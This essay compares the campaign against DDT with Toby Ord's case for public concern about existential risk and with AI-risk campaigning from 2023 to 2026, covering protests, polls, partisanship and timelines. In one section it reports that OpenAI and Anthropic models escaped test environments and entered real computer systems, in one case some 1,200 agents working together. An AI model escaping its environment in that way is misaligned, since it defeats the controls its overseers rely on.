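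Hazel imagines a reader called Ann, who cares most about inequality between groups and distrusts anyone who talks about what "we" should do. Ann knows that appeals to humanity have often served the interests of the powerful. Hazel doubts that cost-benefit analysis would win Ann over, and draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that moral thinking depends on learning to see a thing differently, through small efforts of imagination, before asking what to do about it. A visitor to a museum may find a sculpture crude until a friend describes it as bold, and then see something else in the same sculpture.

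In Hazel's account, Ord does the same for humanity. He describes it as a sixteen-year-old, just old enough to get into serious trouble, and he uses the present tense to tell the story of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, as if it were about to hit us. By the end, Ann has briefly felt some optimism about the human future and begun to see how "we" might be true. Carson's fable of the silent town worked on readers' imaginations in a similar way, but she could follow it with reports of dead robins from real towns, and many of her readers had seen the spray planes. Hazel's comparison is fair as a judgement about writing, but it isn't evidence about whether laws will follow.

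### How much the argument proves

The argument from environmentalism has four steps:

1. Concern for humanity's survival is young, and few people act on it.
2. Concern for the environment was once in much the same position.
3. Within a few decades, it became part of ordinary morality.
4. So the neglect of humanity's survival today does not show that the concern must stay marginal.

The history supports well Ord's modest conclusion that a neglected concern can become mainstream within a lifetime, since one example is enough to show this. Ord exaggerated how little people noticed before the 1960s, but the conclusion still holds because the change between 1965 and 1970 was large.

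Ord's "good chance" is a stronger claim, and a few successes can't establish it, because people forget most of the movements that failed. Suppose ten movements have brought their concerns from the margins into ordinary morality since 1900. If twenty had tried, a new one would have an even chance of success, other things being equal. If a thousand had tried, its chance would be 1 per cent. The successes alone can't show which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has a good list of the failures.

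Ord's own history of the subject includes one of the causes that failed. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein thought that humanity needed a world government to survive nuclear weapons. Both men were extremely famous and the danger was obvious, but no world government was formed.

In The Precipice, Ord warns of the danger of "choosing selectively from history" to tell a simple story of improvement. He answers that the trends are clear at the largest scale, and points to life expectancy, literacy and the fall in extreme poverty. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that human life has improved, but it doesn't help the comparison with environmentalism much, because most causes can still be ignored in a world that improves on average.

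Ord has some reasons for optimism besides the precedents. He thinks the moral case is unusually clear and can appeal to people with very different values, including those who care mainly about their own children or about what they owe to earlier generations. These reasons may well make existential risk a more promising cause than the average neglected one, but how much more promising is a matter of judgement.

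Ord doesn't go further and say that what worked for environmentalists will work again. Hazel reports that his advice to readers includes not being fanatical and not boring people with endless talk about the cause, and she quotes his warning that making it an issue for one political side would be "a disaster". The campaign against DDT depended on more specific conditions, above all a law that DDT's opponents could enforce in court and a chemical that farmers were already giving up. Its methods are therefore a guide only for campaigns with similar conditions.

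### Caring about a problem and solving it

In the interview, Koehler said Ord's examples made her more worried, because the arguments against factory farming and for acting on climate change are clear and more and more people care, yet both problems were still getting worse. Ord replied that much depends on the country, and that Britain had kept raising its standards for farm animals and had gone for periods without burning any coal. He also guessed that the proportion of vegetarians was rising, but Koehler told him it had been "oddly flat". Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, pointed out that people talk about climate change because it has proved the hardest environmental problem, and that they have made progress on many others.

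Ord then conceded that the precedents get only "halfway to the argument". They show that a concern can enter common-sense morality within a generation, but not whether it will "win the day" against other interests.

Whether the comparison holds probably depends on who gains from acting. The United States could ban DDT by itself and benefit from the recovery of its own eagles. Existential risk is different, as Ord explained in the interview. Britain has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so if its government reduces the risk, its citizens receive about 1 per cent of the benefit to people now alive. A government that counted only its own citizens might therefore value the work at a hundredth of its worth to people now alive, and at a far smaller fraction of its worth once future generations are included. He allowed that even this fraction might be enough to make governments act. But by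 this reasoning, climate change, where countries have spent decades urging each other to act first, is a better guide than DDT to the difficulty of getting governments to reduce existential risk.

Ord also thought the science would be harder to agree on. He called the link between carbon emissions and warming "fairly cut and dry", but some of the arguments about why an AI might seek control of the future "pretty abstruse". He did not expect the world's political processes to handle such a question well. This matters because AI was the largest single part of his risk estimate. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that humanity would create something more intelligent than itself within the century, and a 20 per cent chance that it would lose control of the future if that happened, or one in ten overall.

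Ordinary people also have less to do. Recycling and giving up meat became tests of a good person partly because anyone can do them. Ord expects the new threats to come from sudden breakthroughs and a few actors, as nuclear weapons did. A person who worries about a laboratory on another continent has no obvious daily habit to change. But a government may find it easier to regulate a few laboratories than millions of drivers.

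### The anti-nuclear movement

The movement against nuclear weapons is a closer precedent because it concerned the survival of humanity. Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Russell and Einstein joined the movement. In the 1980s the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, because it would also destroy the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues then described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail around the world.

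Ord concludes on page 73 of The Precipice that existential risk is "capable of rousing major global concern", among ordinary people as well as the elite. In the same passage, he says that when the Cold War ended, the risk diminished and "the conversation faded".

The movement against nuclear weapons shows that millions of people can worry about human extinction, and it is stronger evidence of this than anything in the history of pesticides. But it also makes existential risk look more like an old cause that lost the public's attention than a new one that has yet to gain it. Ord dates the first serious thought about human extinction to around 1900, and by 2020 people had been worrying about nuclear war for 75 years.

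Concern about nuclear war also seems to have fallen further than the danger. Ord wrote in 2020 that America and Russia still kept many missiles ready to launch within ten minutes, and that false alarms had continued after the Cold War. He later recalled that nuclear war had seemed "a forgotten menace" when he was writing the book and that he had to remind people it still existed, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since renewed their awareness.

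Public interest in the environment has also risen and fallen, but the EPA had thousands of staff whose jobs did not depend on continued public attention. The Biological Weapons Convention had four employees in 2020. If the existential-risk field gets its own period of public attention, the institutions it sets up during that time may matter more than the number of people it reaches.

### Acting before a disaster

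Ord says humanity is good at learning from trial and error. Clear Lake is a small example. The treatments eliminated most of the lake's grebes, but others could read about the mistake and spray less. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe this way. In the 2020 talk, Ord said we can't wait until the subject is "emotionally resonant because we all remember the catastrophe".

The most serious limit on the comparison is probably that anyone campaigning on a risk that has never done visible harm must persuade people with arguments and forecasts alone. Carson's readers knew about thalidomide, the cranberry scare and fallout in children's teeth, and the politicians of 1970 had seen the Santa Barbara oil spill. Even the anti-nuclear movement could point to Hiroshima.

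Reviewing *The Precipice* for *Australian Book Review*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow noted that governments had not done enough to prevent global heating or a pandemic, even though people had predicted both decades earlier. He also worried that focusing on extinction would distract people from disasters that would not cause it.

A smaller disaster might help move people to act on existential risk. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Ord saw a "newfound willingness to act", according to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and he wanted governments to use it to build permanent institutions. But a smaller disaster can only help if it happens in time and the public hears about it. On 27 October 1962, a month after Silent Spring came out, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed to fire it.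 Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and refused. It was one of the closest calls of the century, but almost nobody knew about it at the time, so it could not rouse the public.

### Slowing technology

The campaigners who followed Carson often asked the government to stop something, but Ord advised against trying to stop technology in general. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said that going slow would be extremely difficult, because if one country held back, others might run ahead and create similar risks. He also said that only a few people cared about humanity's long-term future, and that arguing against technological progress would be "a really poor use of their energies" and would probably alienate the people they needed to convince. He wanted them to work on better institutions and wiser collective decisions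 instead.

Carson had asked for something narrower, and she would have welcomed faster progress in biological control. Ord's objection is weaker against a campaign like hers, which targets one dangerous technology or one way of developing it.

Part of his reasoning is also out of date. According to its description, his 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, would show how the world had "woken up to the very idea of existential risk". The description gives no sign that he had changed his mind about slowing technology. But if many more people now care, a campaign to slow AI need not take up most of the field's time, and it may alienate fewer of the people it is meant to convince. His worry that other countries would get ahead still applies as much as it did in 2020.

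## Campaigning on AI risk, 2023–2026: where the model fits and where it fails

There was no organised campaign to slow AI in 2020, when Ord advised against trying to slow technology. One began in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most advanced AI for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

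The campaign group PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants, one of them told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. They and their colleagues had treated persuading the public as a distraction for decades, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, but Soares now toured to promote the book and spoke at a street protest. In February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont.

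Jacob Coxon reached far more people than any of them. After three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within ten days, tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK.

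On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

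### Protests and polls

The street protests have grown but are still small. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in London on 28 February and called the march the largest AI protest yet, though a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". In July, hundreds marched between AI companies' offices in San Francisco (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). PauseAI's largest rally so far drew about 1,000 people on 21 November, and hundreds joined a London march with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on 5 December (Jordan Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Earth Day in 1970 was some 20,000 times the size of the November rally.

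Online attention has not reliably led to street protests. Nine days after Coxon's posts, about two dozen people protested in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

Many more people tell pollsters that they want AI controlled. In a 2023 British poll that a campaign group helped to run, 60 per cent supported a worldwide ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. American voters in a recent NBC News poll had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

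But in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. In an Anthropic survey that a climate campaigner cites in *Notes from the other existential risk*, 64 per cent worried about job loss and 27 per cent about AI going rogue. Gallup's question about pollution was a harder test because people had to choose pollution over other problems. By that standard, public concern about AI risk is probably closer to concern about pollution in 1965 than in 1970, though Coxon's warning may have changed that since the Seismic poll.

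### Harm, substitutes and second chances

DDT's opponents could show a court dead birds and measurements of thinning eggshells. The nearest AI counterpart came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) reports that some 1,200 AI agents worked together to escape in OpenAI's case.

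Because these escapes really happened, loss of control is much harder to dismiss as science fiction, but they don't show how likely a later model is to take control permanently. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* listed this as a disadvantage compared with climate change, since anyone can measure warming, but AI's capabilities are harder to measure and its risks harder still. Testers have since become better at measuring capabilities, but there is still no measure of the risk itself comparable to Ratcliffe's eggshell index.

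The climate campaigner also doubts that a frightening incident is enough. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistan floods of 2022 did not lead to action in proportion to the problem. After the OpenAI escape, some people quickly pointed out that the company had deliberately switched off the model's guardrails for the test, and news coverage shifted to other stories. The disasters of 1969 had more effect because an already worried public and politicians who wanted its votes were ready to use them.

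Farmers had substitutes for DDT and were already giving it up when Ruckelshaus banned it. AI companies, by contrast, are building more capable models, and their customers want them. Second Thoughts expected that safe AI would never become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power has become cheaper than coal. AI's possible benefits, such as a cure for cancer, are also larger than those of fossil fuels. But a pause would be easier than the DDT ban in one respect, because cotton growers in 1972 had to give up something they already used, while PauseAI wants companies not to build the next generation of models and would leave people free to keep using the present ones.

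Mistakes about DDT could also be corrected. The birds recovered, and the EPA could allow emergency spraying when growers needed it. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might never get another chance. A pause that proved unnecessary could be lifted, though it would have delayed medicines and other benefits, and some people would have died because of the delay. This difference is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than Ruckelshaus had.

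### Who could act

The DDT ban helped American birds even though other countries kept spraying, but a country that stopped developing advanced AI would still face the risk from AI developed elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down, but said the pause must be limited so that Chinese developers did not gain an advantage.

AI is easier to control than carbon emissions in one respect, because control depends on a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two countries rather than on billions of people burning fuel. *Notes from the other existential risk* also warns against assuming that China will never cooperate. Climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, yet it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. That is encouraging, but China had strong commercial reasons to make solar panels and has fewer to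 stop making AI.

EDF's lawyers had an agency to sue and a law that made manufacturers prove their products safe, but Sanders has had to propose a new law. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules for AI developers, but Donald Trump rescinded it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a statute and harder to undo, although Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay it. Britain set up its AI Security Institute to evaluate models, not to license them.

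A plaintiff also needs an injury. Yannacone could bring evidence about the ospreys of Suffolk County, but nobody can show a judge injuries from a catastrophe that has not happened. Opponents of data centres have an easier time because a neighbour can object at a local zoning hearing, although a company that loses a zoning case can build somewhere else. In *To Save a Mountain*, Danver compares these disputes to the campaign over Storm King, a mountain on the Hudson River, which set legal precedents for the environmental movement.

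The sixth condition is competition between the parties, and here AI in late 2026 looks more like the environment in 1970. Candidates of both parties campaigned in the November midterms on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races outside some local ones, but that groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's campaign groups did poorly. As in 1970, a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress. But Nixon feared losing the next election to Muskie, while Trump cannot run again and has less to gain by outbidding his opponents. Much of what the candidates promised concerned jobs, bills and children, so Congress could satisfy voters without doing much about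 the risk of extinction.

### Eight years and ten years

The EPA came eight years after *Silent Spring*, and the DDT order nearly ten. The dates this timetable gives for AI depend on which event is treated as the equivalent of the book.

| Starting point | Agency, after 8 years | Ban, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters, 2023 | 2031 | 2033 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
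| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | 2034 | 2036 |

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than this. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, every date in the table is one to six years too late. In a debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would put every date in the table four to nine years before it.

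A ten-year campaign ending in 2030 would have to have started in 2020, the year Ord published *The Precipice*. If we count instead from 2014, when Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a best-seller, the ban should have arrived in 2024. The campaign against DDT also succeeded quickly by the standards of large movements. British abolitionists needed 20 years to end the slave trade, and governments took 36 years to get from the first World Climate Conference to the Paris Agreement.

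Smaller measures came sooner. Kennedy's advisers reported less than eight months after Carson's book came out, and Biden signed his executive order seven months after the first open letter. If the short forecasts are right, campaigners probably have time for similar measures, such as outside testing and reporting rules, and for emergency action after a serious incident, but they don't have time to build a movement before writing the laws.

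### An industry that admits the danger

Unlike the makers of DDT, who denied that it was dangerous and tried to stop people from reading Carson, the heads of the leading AI companies have been warning about their own product since 2023. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a joint slowdown in principle.

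Sceptics think such warnings are self-serving because they make the products sound all-powerful. Coxon replied that his own was not a "marketing stunt", and he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave (Madison Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026), and it is hard to see how that would help sell its products.

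The charge is more plausible against the companies than against these two men. Amodei asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that the leading American developers could agree to slow down together, and such an agreement could protect them from competitors as well as protecting the public. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, says campaigners should have learned from Exxon not to let an industry set the narrative. But a company that benefits from saying AI is dangerous may still be right, and the escapes in the summer are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

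AI companies' candour about the risks has made it easier to persuade people that the risks are real, but harder to organise opposition to the companies. Carson's opponents gave her publicity by attacking her, whereas an AI company can agree with its critics, promise to be careful and continue developing AI.

### A broad movement or inside influence

Until recently, most people who worked on AI risk preferred to advise officials and companies privately. They can cite Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act as successes. But Biden's order has been revoked, and those parts of the AI Act were at risk within about a year of its passage. These setbacks are the best argument for those who now want a mass movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised voters behind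 them will decide what the law contains.

Many AI-risk campaigners want to follow the climate movement. The writer Erik Hoel summed up its method in 2023 as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, instead recommends that some groups work on changing how the public thinks while others target particular companies or policies. She says this works for the climate because everyone shares the goal of limiting warming. People worried about AI have no such common goal. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug complained about copyright theft, surveillance and damage to the environment, and offered marchers separate blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the crowd at the February march that they had different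 concerns but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

Anton Leicht, a researcher and commentator, thinks such a coalition would hurt the cause. In his view, the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could lose both. He expects crowds to rally for measures such as data-centre bans, and existential risk to drop out of any resulting law. Supporters answer that the public already ranks existential risk last, and that the issue may need allies to get into a law at all. Both sides could be right, in which case a coalition law might include some measures that reduce existential risk and many that don't.

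Campaigning on AI risk also carries a risk of violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Some people outside the field cheered it online. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, within weeks of hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he talked of burning down the labs. Transformer counters that decades of climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. Rogers adds that disruptive protest can benefit moderate groups, as she thinks Insulate Britain's roadblocks did in the case of home insulation, but that violence can discredit a whole movement.

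The campaign against DDT doesn't fit either side's plan very well. Private advice did little to restrict DDT until the lawsuits began, but a small group of scientists and lawyers with one precise demand won the case. Public concern helped them mainly by making politicians willing to act.

### How the environment became a party issue

PauseAI US wants to keep AI policy from dividing Americans by party, as climate policy now does. Jeffrey Heninger studied how the climate divide arose for AI Impacts, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI. His *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* compares existing polls across issues, countries and decades. Among 21 priorities in a recent Pew survey, protecting the environment had the largest gap between the parties, at 47 percentage points. Across 17 rich countries in 2021, the American gap on climate was almost twice as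 large as any other, and seven countries had no significant gap. In the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about environmental spending since the 1970s, the gap had closed by the end of the 1980s, but Republican support then fell sharply.

Heninger concluded that the split was not inevitable. As *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises his account, environmentalists and climate scientists allied themselves with Democrats such as Al Gore and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. Fossil fuel companies took advantage of this, and unpopular proposals such as an energy tax helped them.

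He also tested whether taking sides had at least made the movement more effective. In AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, he listed the environmental laws that two official guides treat as major, added their main amendments and forerunners, and counted how many passed in each presidential term. Far more passed from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or since. The Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but it did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Congress may have passed fewer new laws partly because it had already passed many good ones, but that can't explain the unratified treaties.

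The figures show that the parties split, but they are weaker evidence of who caused the split. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* objects that Heninger relied mostly on ruling out other explanations and gave little evidence of what campaigners did. The reviewer suggests that a clash became unavoidable once laws seriously threatened fossil fuel companies' profits. An AI pause would threaten profits from the beginning. In August 2025, backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. If the reviewer is right, being polite to both parties may delay a split over AI but won't prevent one.

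AI does not yet seem to divide Americans by party as the environment does. Candidates from both parties campaigned on its harms in November, and Danver describes opposition to data centres as bipartisan. These are better evidence about politicians and local disputes than about what voters think of extinction. But the environment was also bipartisan for about twenty years after Earth Day, and Sanders, the most prominent politician now calling for a pause in AI, is well to the left of most Democrats. Campaigners who take Heninger's advice would look for a Republican to co-sponsor Sanders's bill.
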